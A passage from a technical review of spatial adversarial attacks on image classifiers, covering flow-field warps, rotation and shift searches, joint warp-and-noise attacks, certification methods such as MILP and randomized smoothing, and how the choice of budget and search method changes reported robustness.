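The slope can also differ on the two sides of a pixel. The white pixel at the edge darkens if its arrow points towards the black side and stays the same if it points the other way. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note that bilinear interpolation is continuous but can have kinks where one group of four pixels meets the next. The all-zero flow field puts every arrow exactly on such a point. A random start moves the arrows to points where the slope is well defined.

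Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, give the exact change for arrows that stay within one group of four pixels. Let the arrow's horizontal and vertical parts have lengths h and v. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the horizontal, vertical and diagonal neighbours on that side are brighter than the pixel itself. Their formula can be rearranged as

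$$\tilde{x} - x = a h + b v + (c - a - b)\,h v$$

The first two terms are the approximation above, and the last is its error. For a black pixel that touches a white area only at one corner, a and b are zero and c is 255. With h = v = 0.2, the approximation gives no change, but the pixel brightens by 10 levels.

From this formula they work out where a warp can change a pixel more than added noise can. Suppose the noise may change each value by up to δ, and each component of an arrow may be up to ε pixels long. The warp can change a pixel more if the pixel differs from a horizontal or vertical neighbour by more than δ/ε, and the noise can change it more if it differs from all eight neighbours by less than δ/(2ε). With δ = 8 levels and ε = 0.3 pixels, these thresholds are about 27 and 13 levels.

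Alaifari and colleagues' 2018 measurements with ADef show how much the conversion between displacement and pixel change varies in practice. They reported the largest pixel change and the longest displacement vector, each averaged over the successful attacks. Dividing one average by the other gives a rough conversion rate.

| Network | Average longest arrow | Average largest pixel change | Levels per pixel of movement |
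|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 1.195 pixels | 190 levels | 159 |
| MNIST-B | 1.084 pixels | 195 levels | 180 |
| Inception-v3 (ImageNet) | 0.598 pixels | 52 levels | 87 |
| ResNet-101 (ImageNet) | 0.556 pixels | 48 levels | 86 |

A one-pixel displacement changes the digits about twice as much as the photographs, as expected for white strokes on a black background. The photographs still change by many times the usual ImageNet pixel budget of 4 levels, although Alaifari and colleagues found the altered examples they showed visually indistinguishable from the originals.

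The rate also stops holding for larger displacements, because a pixel value cannot change by more than the full range. Alaifari and colleagues warped one handwritten 9 towards several wrong labels. The warp towards a 2 had a maximum displacement of 1.39 pixels and changed some pixel's value by 98% of the range. The warp towards a 1 had a maximum displacement of 2.53 pixels, but its largest change in pixel value was 96% of the range.

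Displacement also lacks the symmetry of pixel distance. If one image lies in the ε-ball around another, the second also lies in the ball around the first. But when a white dot one pixel wide moves by 0.3 pixels on a black background, its light spreads over two pixels with values of 178.5 and 76.5. No warp of the new image can restore the original dot, because interpolation never produces a value above 178.5.

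### Flow fields can be averaged, but warped images often cannot

A set is convex if every weighted average of two members is also a member. The pixel ε-ball is convex, and so is the set of flow fields within a displacement budget, because averaging two displacements of at most 0.3 pixels gives a displacement of at most 0.3 pixels. Adding a smoothness bound keeps the set of flow fields convex.

The images that these flow fields produce behave differently when averaged. For example, suppose an attacker can shift a picture of a white vertical line, one pixel wide on a black background, by up to one pixel. Averaging the picture shifted one pixel left with the picture shifted one pixel right gives two grey lines with black between them, which no single shift can produce.

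If every pixel can move separately, the double exposure becomes possible. The pixels on either side of the old line each take their value from half a pixel away, towards the line, and the pixel on the line takes its value from a full pixel away. The displacements of the line pixel and one of its neighbours then differ by 1.5 pixels, so any smoothness bound below 1.5 rules out the double exposure but still allows both original shifts.

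When images are greyscale and there is no smoothness bound, the allowed images always form a convex set. Each pixel can take any value in a continuous range, independently of the other pixels, so the set is a box. Ruoss and colleagues prove that their box contains exactly the images the displacement budget allows.

This pattern does not hold for colour images because the same arrow applies to all of a pixel's colour channels, as Zhang and colleagues specify for their attack. If a black stripe one pixel wide separates a red area from a blue one, a budget of 0.3 pixels lets a black pixel gain about 76 levels of red or about 76 levels of blue. It cannot gain the average, 38 levels of each, because its arrow cannot point towards both areas at once.

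Ruoss and colleagues enclose the allowed colour images in the smallest possible box. To estimate how tight it is, they tried 10,000 random warps of up to one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the resulting pixel ranges covered 98.84% of the box, so its sides are hardly longer than they need to be. Warped images still cannot fill the box, because a flow field has only 2,048 adjustable numbers and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the allowed images are like a thin sheet inside a solid block.

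An attacker can largely ignore the shape of this sheet by searching among flow fields, where getting back inside the budget only means shortening arrows. Searching among images would require finding the nearest permitted warp after every step, which is much harder. The loss can still have many separate peaks, as it can for pixel attacks, and the picture's content now adds to them. An arrow in a flat area has a gradient of zero even if a sharp edge lies two pixels away, well within the budget, because interpolation uses only the four nearest pixels.

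Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient steps work poorly for rotations and shifts. Sun and colleagues report that the loss becomes much more regular when the attacker can also move pixels individually, and they show plots of the loss surface as evidence. This is encouraging for gradient-based attacks, but each plot shows only two directions, and their CIFAR-10 attack has 2,054 parameters.

The shape of the image set matters more for a certificate. Batten and colleagues describe the task as finding the smallest lead the correct class has over each other class across all allowed images. The network is certified if a lower bound on each of these leads is positive. Computing such bounds is already difficult for pixel budgets because the network is not convex, even though the set of images is. For rotations, shifts, scaling and shearing, the set of images is not convex either.

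*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) likewise contrasts an ℓ∞ budget, whose region of images has a simple formula, with a range of angles and shifts, whose region does not have linear boundaries. Researchers therefore enclose the transformed images in a larger set that existing proof tools can handle. A proof of robustness for the larger set also covers the transformed images. But if the proof fails, the cause may be an image that no permitted transformation produces, so robustness to the permitted transformations remains undecided.

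Ruoss and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that reads two pixels. Each pixel may move by up to half a pixel in either direction, and γ limits the difference between the two displacements to 0.25 pixels. In the enclosing box, the correct class could trail by 0.125 points, so the proof fails. That worst case requires the first displacement to be half a pixel to the right and the second half a pixel to the left, a difference four times as large as γ allows. With γ included in the calculation, the correct class leads by at least 0.0625 points and the network is certified.

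For rotations and similar movements, Batten and colleagues fit the enclosing set more closely by bounding each pixel value with several straight segments instead of one. This settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) reports that existing methods were too slow to use during training because of the step that encloses the images, rather than the step that follows them through the network. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) still found no existing method that was precise, fast and able to handle large networks. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) develops linear bounds on pixel values for changes of camera viewpoint.

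### Warping and changing colours in one attack

Zhang and Wang's joint attack uses both budgets. It warps the picture and then adds a change δ to the pixel values:

$$\bar{x} = T(x, \omega) + \delta, \qquad \|\omega\|_{2,\infty} \le \varepsilon_\omega, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_x$$

The pixel ball is centred on the warped picture, and all values must stay in the valid range. With a displacement budget of 0.3 pixels and a pixel budget of 8 levels, a white pixel at a sharp edge can lose about 76 levels through the warp and another 8 through δ, so it may end up about 84 levels from its original value. If the ball were centred on the original picture, the edge could hardly move.

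Jordan and colleagues build joint attacks as a chain of layers, each with its own limit. They prove that a warp and added noise together can produce images that neither can produce alone, provided the original image has one pixel above their upper contrast threshold and another below their lower one. All 384 CIFAR-10 images they checked met this condition. The proof covers displacement vectors with components of up to one pixel, while their experiments allow up to 1.6 pixels.

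To search within both budgets, Zhang and Wang use a double-pass algorithm. It starts with a random flow field and a random δ, and repeats two steps:

1. Build the altered picture, calculate the gradient for the arrows, and update ω by the generalized gradient sign method.
2. Build the picture again with the new arrows, calculate the gradient for the colour values, and update δ with an ordinary PGD step.

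The second pass recalculates the gradient for δ because δ belongs to fixed positions in the frame, and each position shows slightly different content once the arrows have changed. A one-pass version would need half the computation, but it would calculate both gradients from the same picture.

In Zhang and Wang's tests, training with one-pass attacks produced a much less robust network than training with double-pass attacks. A single-step pixel attack even raised the one-pass network's accuracy from 91.8% to 95.5%, which suggests that its gradients had become unreliable for finding its weaknesses. This comparison concerns training, so it does not show that a one-pass attack finds fewer failures in a trained network. Jordan and colleagues optimised all layers at once, and their combined attacks were still stronger than the separate ones.

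The order of the two changes affects what the pixel budget allows. Interpolation is a weighted average, so warping a picture that already contains δ gives

$$T(x + \delta, \omega) = T(x, \omega) + T(\delta, \omega)$$

No value in T(δ, ω) can exceed ε_x, because averaging cannot increase the largest change. Any picture the attacker can make by changing colours first can therefore also be made by warping first, with the same two budgets. The reverse is not true, because warping second partly erases fine patterns. For example, if δ alternates between +8 and −8 levels from one column to the next, a shift of 0.3 pixels reduces it to 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 8 = 3.2 levels, whereas an attacker who warps first can still add the full 8.

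Putting the warp first can therefore never raise true robust accuracy. Jordan and colleagues found that the order did not significantly affect their attacks' success. However, Zhang and Wang measured 53.1% accuracy with the warp first and 48.5% with the colour change first, using the same network and budgets. For at least another 4.6% of the test images, the warp-first attack must have missed a picture within its budget that would have fooled the network.

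## Does the attack find the worst image within the budget?

A budget determines which altered images an attacker may submit, but the attacker still has to find the most damaging one. Two teams can test the same network under the same budget and report very different accuracies because one searched better. Since a search can miss the most damaging image, an attack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. For rotations and shifts, one common type of search has given estimates up to 80 percentage points too high.

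### Three searches of the same box

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching their box of rotations up to 30° and shifts up to about 10% of the image size:

- Gradient search starts at a random rotation and shift and takes 200 steps of PGD on the three numbers, with a step size of 1% of each number's range.
- Worst-of-10 tries ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
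- Grid search tries 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations.

Gradient search needs full access to the network, while the other two need only its outputs. The table gives the accuracies from 2017. "Random movements" means training on pictures rotated and shifted by random amounts from the same box.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
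|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST | Pixel attacks | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixel attacks | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random movements | 90.02% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet | Random movements | 65.96% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

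On the standard CIFAR-10 network, ten random guesses lowered accuracy far more than 200 gradient steps, and grid search found failures on nearly every picture. In the last row, accuracy was slightly higher after gradient search than on unaltered pictures. A search can avoid this by always including the unaltered picture among its candidates.

A weak search can also rank two networks in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, the standard network scores 29 points higher than the one trained on pixel attacks under gradient search, but 3 points lower under the grid. On MNIST, the network trained on pixel attacks scores slightly higher than the standard network under gradient search, but far lower under the grid.

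### Why gradient steps get stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images against rotation angle and horizontal shift. The surfaces have many peaks, many of them low. The MNIST surfaces have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient can't guide a search.

Suppose a network misclassifies a picture when the loss is above 0.7, and that as the picture is rotated, the loss has one peak of 0.4 at 8° and another of 1.2 at −24°. A gradient search that starts at 3° climbs to 8° and stays there, because every small step away lowers the loss. The picture then counts as correctly classified. A grid search with 2° steps includes −24° and finds the failure.

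For pixel attacks, by contrast, earlier work found that different peaks tend to have similar heights, so it matters little which one PGD reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the uneven surface is such an obstacle for spatial attacks because they have only three numbers to adjust.

Random guessing does well when a large part of the box fools the network. If a share f of all combinations does so, the chance that k random tries include at least one of them is

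$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

If 20% of the combinations in the grid fool the network, ten random tries find one that does 89% of the time. If only 1% do, ten tries succeed less than 10% of the time, and a hundred succeed only 63% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues found that only a small number of combinations fooled the network for most pictures, but at least a fifth of the grid did for a significant fraction of them.

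Barbany Mayor tried an evolution strategy, which learns from earlier guesses without using gradients. It draws each new transformation from a bell curve centred on the worst one found so far. If the new one is worse, the curve moves there and widens; otherwise it narrows. On ordinary MNIST networks whose accuracy under the grid was zero, accuracy under this attack was 37.61% after 10 tries and 37.87% after 100. Worst-of-10 was more effective, lowering accuracy to 27.19%. Barbany Mayor suggests that the most damaging transformations usually lie near the extremes of the box, which a bell curve seldom reaches. Accuracy held steady between 10 and 100 tries even though every picture could still be made to fail, so a steady result doesn't show that the search has found the worst transformations.

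Gradient search may still be useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotations and shifts found by gradient steps, and it scored 88.84% under gradient search but 64.26% under the grid. Another network trained this way, with an extra penalty for changing its answer when the picture moved, reached 78.93% under the grid, the best CIFAR-10 result in their main comparison.

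### How fine does the grid have to be?

Grid search also gives an upper estimate, because it skips everything between its points. On CIFAR-10, its 775 combinations of rotation and shift are spaced 2° and 1.5 pixels apart. On ImageNet, the shifts are 12 pixels apart.

Yang and colleagues checked the effect on CIFAR-10 with a grid of 7,500 combinations of 75 angles and ten shifts in each direction. They had trained all three networks on the worst of ten random movements.

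| Pictures used in training | 775 combinations | 7,500 combinations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and moved | 68.14% | 65.69% | 2.45 points |
| Moved only | 70.35% | 68.28% | 2.07 points |
| Original and moved, with a penalty for different outputs | 75.89% | 74.58% | 1.31 points |

The order of the networks did not change, and the drops were similar on CIFAR-100 and below one point on SVHN. Yang and colleagues therefore used the smaller grid for their other tests, which seems reasonable for networks like these. The check did not include ordinary networks, but their CIFAR-10 accuracy under the smaller grid was already below 10%, so it could not fall much further. The check also does not cover the 12-pixel gaps on ImageNet, which are more of a concern.

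The finer grid may have missed failures that the coarser one found. Its ten evenly spaced shifts from −3 to 3 pixels include neither 0 nor 1.5, so the two grids have almost no combinations in common. Counting a picture as a failure when the network fails on either grid would give a lower accuracy estimate than either grid alone.

Adding Barbany Mayor's shear and two scale factors, with five values each, would increase the number of combinations from 775 to 96,875. Barbany Mayor's paper used only random tries in this larger box. Its most robust network had 75.91% accuracy under the worst of 10 tries and 39.58% under the worst of 100, and nothing suggests that accuracy would stop falling with more tries.

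### Free warps leave only gradient search

A grid search is impossible for free warps. Even with only two values for each of the 2,048 numbers in a CIFAR-10 flow field, the number of combinations would have 617 digits.

Zhang and Wang found gradient search fairly effective here, unlike Engstrom and colleagues, who used it on rotations. One likely reason is that the search gets stuck on a low peak only if no direction leads upwards, and a free warp has more directions to try because it has 2,048 adjustable numbers instead of three.

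The evidence that the attack finds the worst image is strongest for ordinary networks. With a displacement budget of 0.3 pixels, Zhang and Wang's search reduced one network's accuracy to 0.1%, so a perfect search could lower it by at most another 0.1 percentage points. The search reduced the accuracy of a network trained on multi-step pixel attacks from 85.7% to 45.6%, but there is no grid search to show how much lower a perfect search would bring it. When Zhang and Wang varied the number of steps against a network of this type, the first step reduced accuracy significantly and additional steps reduced it further.

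### When more steps change the ranking

Zhang and Wang also trained networks with several budgets on one-step joint attacks, which warp a picture and change its colours. They tested every network with the same pixel attack, PGD at 8 colour levels, using 20 steps and 100 steps. The table shows the networks trained with a displacement budget of 0.3 pixels.

| Pixel budget in training | Accuracy, 20 steps | Accuracy, 100 steps | Drop |
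|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 61.6% | 60.3% | 1.3 points |
| 4 levels | 57.8% | 57.0% | 0.8 points |
| 6 levels | 57.5% | 57.1% | 0.4 points |
| 8 levels | 64.0% | 52.7% | 11.3 points |

The network trained at 8 levels ranks first against 20 attack steps and last against 100. At displacement budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 pixels, the networks trained at 8 levels rank third and second with 20 steps, and they also fall to last with 100. They lose 10.8 and 12.1 points, while the others lose no more than 1.2. This matters because Zhang and Wang used the network trained at 8 levels and 0.3 pixels to represent their method in most of their other comparisons, which used 20-step attacks. With 20 steps, it leads the network trained on multi-step pixel attacks by 64.0% to 44.9%. Zhang and Wang give no 100-step result for the network trained on pixel attacks, so the true size of the lead is unclear.

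A one-step attack lowered the joint network's accuracy from 92.1% to 88.7%, while 20 steps at the same budget lowered it to 64.0%. For the network trained on multi-step attacks, the two accuracies were much closer, at 54.9% and 44.9%. This suggests that one-step training partly taught the joint network to defeat one-step attacks rather than to classify altered pictures correctly.

The 20-step joint attack also missed failures. It left the joint network with 53.1% accuracy, while the 100-step pixel attack left it with 52.7%. A joint attacker can leave every arrow at zero and change only the colours, so the true accuracy under the joint budget is at most 52.7%. Zhang and Wang report no test of this network with more than 20 steps of the spatial attack, so its 68.0% accuracy under warps may also be too high.

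*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, now the usual way to search for the worst image in pixel attacks. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes with FAB, which searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The paper gives two reasons for using different attacks: one may fail badly on some networks where another still works well, and two with the same overall success rate may succeed on different images. If each leaves 60% accuracy, the two together could leave as little as 20%.

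*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still says that adversarial robustness is often improperly quantified. It repeats a 2019 checklist for testers, which covers adapting attacks to the defence, using several different attacks and checking that each has converged. It then uses AutoAttack with several ℓ∞ budgets. For warps, a tester could similarly run several searches within one displacement budget and keep the worst result for each image.

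### From a displacement limit to a proof

A certificate proves that no image within the budget changes the network's answer, so no search is needed. Ruoss and colleagues were the first to produce certificates for free warps. They calculate the lowest and highest values each pixel can take, then follow these ranges through the network.

A pixel may take its new value from anywhere in a small region around its old position. Between any four neighbouring pixels, interpolation gives the value at horizontal position v and vertical position w as

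$$A + Bv + Cw + Dvw$$

With v held fixed, the value is linear in w, so its extremes lie on the edge of the region. If the limit applies separately to the horizontal and vertical parts of an arrow, the region is a square. The value is also linear along each side, so its extremes are at the corners. For a limit below one pixel, checking nine points is enough: the pixel's own position, the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its four sides.

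Suppose all rows of a picture are the same, and a pixel with value 100 has a left neighbour of 60 and a right neighbour of 200. With a limit of 0.3 pixels, its value can fall to 100 − 0.3 × 40 = 88 or rise to 100 + 0.3 × 100 = 130. If the limit is on the arrow's ordinary length, the region is a disc, and finding the extremes involves a fourth-degree equation. Ruoss and colleagues warn that approximate solutions, such as those from gradient descent, would not guarantee valid ranges.

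Their toy network from the previous section shows how the proof continues. Its two pixels have the values x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, and within the half-pixel limit they can range from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.25 to 0.75. The network calculates

$$h_1 = \max(2x_0 - x_1 + 0.25,\; 0), \qquad h_2 = \max(x_1 - x_0 + 0.125,\; 0)$$

and gives the wrong class a score of −2h₁ and the right class a score of −h₁ + h₂. On the unaltered picture the scores are 0 and 0.625.

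Following the ranges separately, the wrong class can score between −1 and 0, and the right class between −0.375 and 0.875. The ranges overlap, so there is no proof. But this calculation lets h₁ be 0 in one score and 0.5 in the other, which cannot happen in a single picture. Subtracting the scores first gives the lead of the right class:

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\ge\; x_1 - x_0 + 0.125 \;\ge\; 0.25 - 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125$$

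The lead is always positive, so the network is certified without any smoothness bound.

Ruoss and colleagues then make the problem harder by changing the +0.125 in h₂ to −0.125. The same calculation now gives only −0.125, and they need the smoothness bound γ, which limits how much neighbouring arrows may differ. It applies to arrows, while the network reads pixel values, so they connect the two with straight-line limits. Let v and w now be the horizontal displacements of the first and second pixel. Then

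$$x_0 \le 0.125 + 0.25v, \qquad x_1 \ge 0.5 + 0.5w$$

Substituting these limits gives

$$\text{lead} \;\ge\; x_1 - x_0 - 0.125 \;\ge\; 0.25 + 0.25w + 0.25(w - v)$$

The budget requires w to be at least −0.5, and γ = 0.25 requires w − v to be at least −0.25. The lead is therefore at least 0.25 − 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625, and the proof succeeds. The straight lines lose some precision. For example, when the first pixel does not move, its value is 0, but the line allows anything up to 0.125. In a real network, a linear program (a standard method for optimising under linear limits) does the substitution for all the pixels at once.

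### What the certified rates cover

Ruoss and colleagues tested 100 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used two main verifiers, which are programs that follow the ranges through the network. DeepPoly keeps one lower and one upper straight-line limit for each unit, which is fast but loose. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) represents the networks they tested exactly but is slow, and they stopped it after five minutes per image. The table gives the percentage of images certified for a small MNIST network trained on warps of up to 0.5 pixels. The displacement limit applies separately to each arrow's horizontal and vertical parts.

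| Displacement limit | Verifier | No γ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 pixels | DeepPoly | 51 | 78 | 91 | 92 |
| 0.3 pixels | MILP | 97 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
| 0.4 pixels | DeepPoly | 6 | 40 | 75 | 77 |
| 0.4 pixels | MILP | 89 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| 0.5 pixels | DeepPoly | 0 | 7 | 32 | 35 |
| 0.5 pixels | MILP | 76 | 85 | 88 | 89 |

At 0.4 pixels, adding γ = 0.001 raises DeepPoly's rate from 6% to 77% on the same network. As Ruoss and colleagues point out, the 77% covers a much smaller set of warps. With γ = 0.001, the border rule prevents any pixel in these 28-pixel images from moving more than 0.027 pixels horizontally or vertically.

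DeepPoly's 6% figure greatly underestimates the network's robustness. MILP certified 89% of the images against the same full set of warps, so at least 83 of the 100 images were safe but DeepPoly could not certify them. MILP can also miss safe images. At 0.3 pixels, its rate falls from 99% to 98% when γ tightens from 0.01 to 0.001, although tightening γ only removes warps and so can't make an image less safe. The time limit is a likely cause.

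Ruoss and colleagues also used MILP to show that their attack can miss a warp that fools the network. For greyscale images without a smoothness bound, the pixel ranges and MILP are both exact, so any image found unsafe by MILP must have such a warp. On one digit, the attack found none at 0.3 pixels, although MILP showed that one exists. With a smoothness bound, they could not tell whether the attack or the proof had failed, because the straight-line limits are approximate.

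On CIFAR-10, MILP certified 87% at 0.4 pixels without γ for a residual network with 108,000 neurons. The network classifies only 27.70% of test images correctly, so the certification rates are not robust accuracies. The 87% must either leave out misclassified images or include some on which the network always gives the same wrong answer. If it covers only correctly classified images, the certified robust accuracy is about 24%. Adding γ = 0.1 raised the rate by two percentage points and increased the average time from 446 to 1,168 seconds per image.

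### Certificates for rotations and shifts

A certificate for rotation covers every angle in a range, unlike a grid. DeepG (Balunović et al., 2019) finds linear bounds on each pixel's value as a function of the angle, shift or other parameters. DeepPoly then checks the region these bounds enclose, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* describes.

DeepG finds its limits by combining sampling with optimisation. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021), which extends the method to three-dimensional shapes, describes the limits as sound, meaning they never exclude a possible value. They also approach the best possible straight lines as the number of samples grows. But even the best straight line fits a curve poorly over a wide range, so a proof for 1° is much easier than one for 60°.

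Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a vote. The new classifier turns the picture by many random angles, asks the network about each version and gives the most common answer. If an attacker turns the picture slightly first, most of the random angles are still ones that could have come up before, so the vote cannot change much. Suppose the random angles follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning class gets at least a share p of the votes. If rotations combined perfectly, the answer would be safe for any rotation smaller than

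$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. With σ = 10° and p = 90%, r is about 12.8°.

Rotating a digital image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle, because each rotation interpolates the pixels again. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) therefore bounds the interpolation error. It offers a heuristic guarantee, a guarantee for a distribution of images, and a guarantee for each individual image.

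A smoothing certificate applies to the voting classifier, not the original network, and holds only with high probability because the vote shares are estimated from a limited number of samples. Engstrom and colleagues had tested a similar vote without a proof. It raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the grid from 71.15% to 81.52%, but lowered an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%.

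*GSmooth* (2022) called the performance of non-random certificates such as DeepG's unsatisfactory on realistic datasets. Ruoss and colleagues note that smoothing scales to ImageNet, but that the versions available in 2021 could not handle combined transformations. Those versions therefore could not handle the box of rotations and shifts, which combines the two.

*Certified geometric robustness*, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, presents Super-DeepG, a newer non-random method that tightens the straight-line limits and runs on graphics processors. It covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and the paper reports better precision and speed than earlier methods.

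*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* shows how small certified ranges can still be in 2026. It tests existing benchmark networks against camera rotations of up to 5° in one direction. The table gives the percentage of cases proved robust.

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (rotates the picture) | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilts up or down) | 5 | 10 | 0 |
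| Yaw (turns left or right) | 25 | 7 | 0 |

The roll range is a twelfth of the ±30° that Engstrom and colleagues allow, and it includes no shift. The traffic-sign runs also included changes in the camera's position, and 178 of them reached the time limit without an answer, so the zeros for traffic signs do not mean that the networks failed on every sign.

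## How does the choice of budget change which model looks more robust?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training on pixel attacks also protects a network against spatial attacks. Engstrom and colleagues describe the two kinds of robustness as largely orthogonal, meaning that a gain in one brings little gain in the other. Zhang and Wang conclude that the two kinds partly overlap. The table compares ordinary networks with networks trained on pixel attacks ("pixel-trained" below). The first two rows show Engstrom and colleagues' results (2017), and the other three show Zhang and Wang's (2019).

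| Images | Spatial budget | Ordinary network | Pixel-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | rotation ±30°, shift ±3 pixels | 2.80% | 6.02% |
| MNIST | rotation ±30°, shift ±3 pixels | 26.02% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | free warp, 0.3 pixels | 0.1% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | free warp, 0.3 pixels | 0.0% | 24.6% |
| SVHN | free warp, 0.3 pixels | 7.3% | 76.7% |

On CIFAR-10, pixel training adds 3 points under a budget whose rotations and shifts can move a corner pixel by 15.5 pixels, and 45 points under a budget with a 0.3-pixel limit. The first movement is about fifty times the second limit, but the two studies also used different networks, search methods and kinds of movement.

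### Can the network or the search explain the gap?

The network probably does not explain it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested wide residual networks, the type that Zhang and Wang used, against rotations within ±30° and shifts within ±3 pixels. They searched a full grid of rotations and shifts for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network scored 5.9% and the one trained on pixel attacks of 4/255 scored about 9%, so the gain was again about 3 points.

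On MNIST, their ordinary network scored 0.0% and their pixel-trained one 0.2%. We can't tell from these scores whether pixel training does harm, because the ordinary network was already at zero. Engstrom and colleagues report separate MNIST results for shifts and rotations. Pixel training lowered accuracy on shifts from 89.80% to 34.13% but raised it slightly on rotations, from 70.98% to 72.03%, so a study that tested only rotations would have found no harm.

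Zhang and Wang's gradient search may have missed damaging warps, which would make their 45.6% too high and could explain part of the gap.

### Does the size of the movement matter, or the kind?

When both networks fail on almost every picture, their accuracies can differ only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues' separate budgets for shifts and rotations allow larger differences. Their grid includes the unaltered picture, so dividing each accuracy under attack by the accuracy on unaltered pictures gives the share of originally correct answers that remain correct.

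| Movement (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | Pixel-trained | Ordinary, share surviving | Pixel-trained, share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.62% | 80.21% | 100% | 100% |
| Shifts | 66.17% | 59.02% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Rotations | 24.71% | 20.98% | 26.7% | 26.2% |
| Both | 2.80% | 6.02% | 3.0% | 7.5% |

The pixel-trained network is more accurate than the other network only when the attacker can combine shifts and rotations. Against shifts or rotations alone, it is less accurate, mostly because it makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Both networks keep nearly the same share of their original accuracy under these attacks, so pixel training gives hardly any protection even where neither network's accuracy is close to zero.

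Taken together, the two studies fill only half of the table that would separate size from kind.

| | No pixel moves more than 0.3 pixels | Pixels may move up to 15.5 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Free warp | 0.1% → 45.6% | not tested |
| Rotation and shift | not tested | 2.80% → 6.02% |

We would learn little from the upper right cell, because a warp that large can scramble a CIFAR-10 picture completely. We can partly predict the lower left cell. Shifts of up to 3 pixels left an ordinary network with 66.17% accuracy, so shifts of up to 0.3 pixels should leave it with at least about that much. A free warp of the same size leaves an ordinary network with 0.1%. The kind of movement therefore matters, whatever the effect of size, because at 0.3 pixels an ordinary network's accuracy collapses only when pixels can move separately. Pixel training partly prevents this collapse.

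A likely reason is that a small free warp resembles pixel noise. A movement of 0.3 pixels changes a pixel's value by at most the usual 8 colour levels wherever brightness varies by less than about 27 levels per pixel, while a movement of 3 pixels does so only where it varies by less than 2.7. The attacker can also choose each arrow separately to make that pixel brighter or darker, much as in a pixel attack. Zhang and Wang likewise attribute the overlap to both attacks changing pixel values.

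### Testing the same networks with both kinds of movement

Sun and colleagues tested the same pixel-trained networks against free warps and a six-number attack that rotates, shifts and scales the picture. With more PGD steps in training, accuracy under warps rose on all three datasets, while accuracy under the six-number attack tended to fall. The table gives their scores for ordinary and pixel-trained networks, each averaged over four attack strengths.

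| Images | Warps, ordinary | Warps, pixel-trained | Six-number attack, ordinary | Six-number attack, pixel-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 14.36% | 38.23% | 16.70% | 12.77% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.34% | 72.29% | 57.28% | 18.94% |
| Caltech-256 | 34.59% | 87.96% | 49.73% | 21.71% |

This design removes differences between networks, but it again compares a tiny free warp with a very large rigid movement. On CIFAR-10, the warp attack takes at most 15 steps of 0.001, so each part of an arrow can reach 0.015 if the attack starts from the unaltered picture. The six-number attack takes steps of 0.05 and can reach 0.75. If both use coordinates from −1 to 1 across the picture, these limits are 0.24 pixels for the warp and 12 pixels for a shift.

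The search method may also have produced the apparent harm on CIFAR-10. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, a similar fall under gradient search became a small rise under grid search. The rise under warps is better supported because Zhang and Wang also found it.

Kamath et al. (2021), in *Can We Have It All?*, report that spatial robustness drops progressively as the pixel perturbations used in training grow. They measure average accuracy over spatial transformations, so a failed search for the worst case cannot explain their result. But some of the drop could come from lower accuracy on unaltered images. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel perturbations was 12.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images, but only 2.6 points less accurate on randomly rotated and shifted ones.

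### Later tests with a limited version of stAdv

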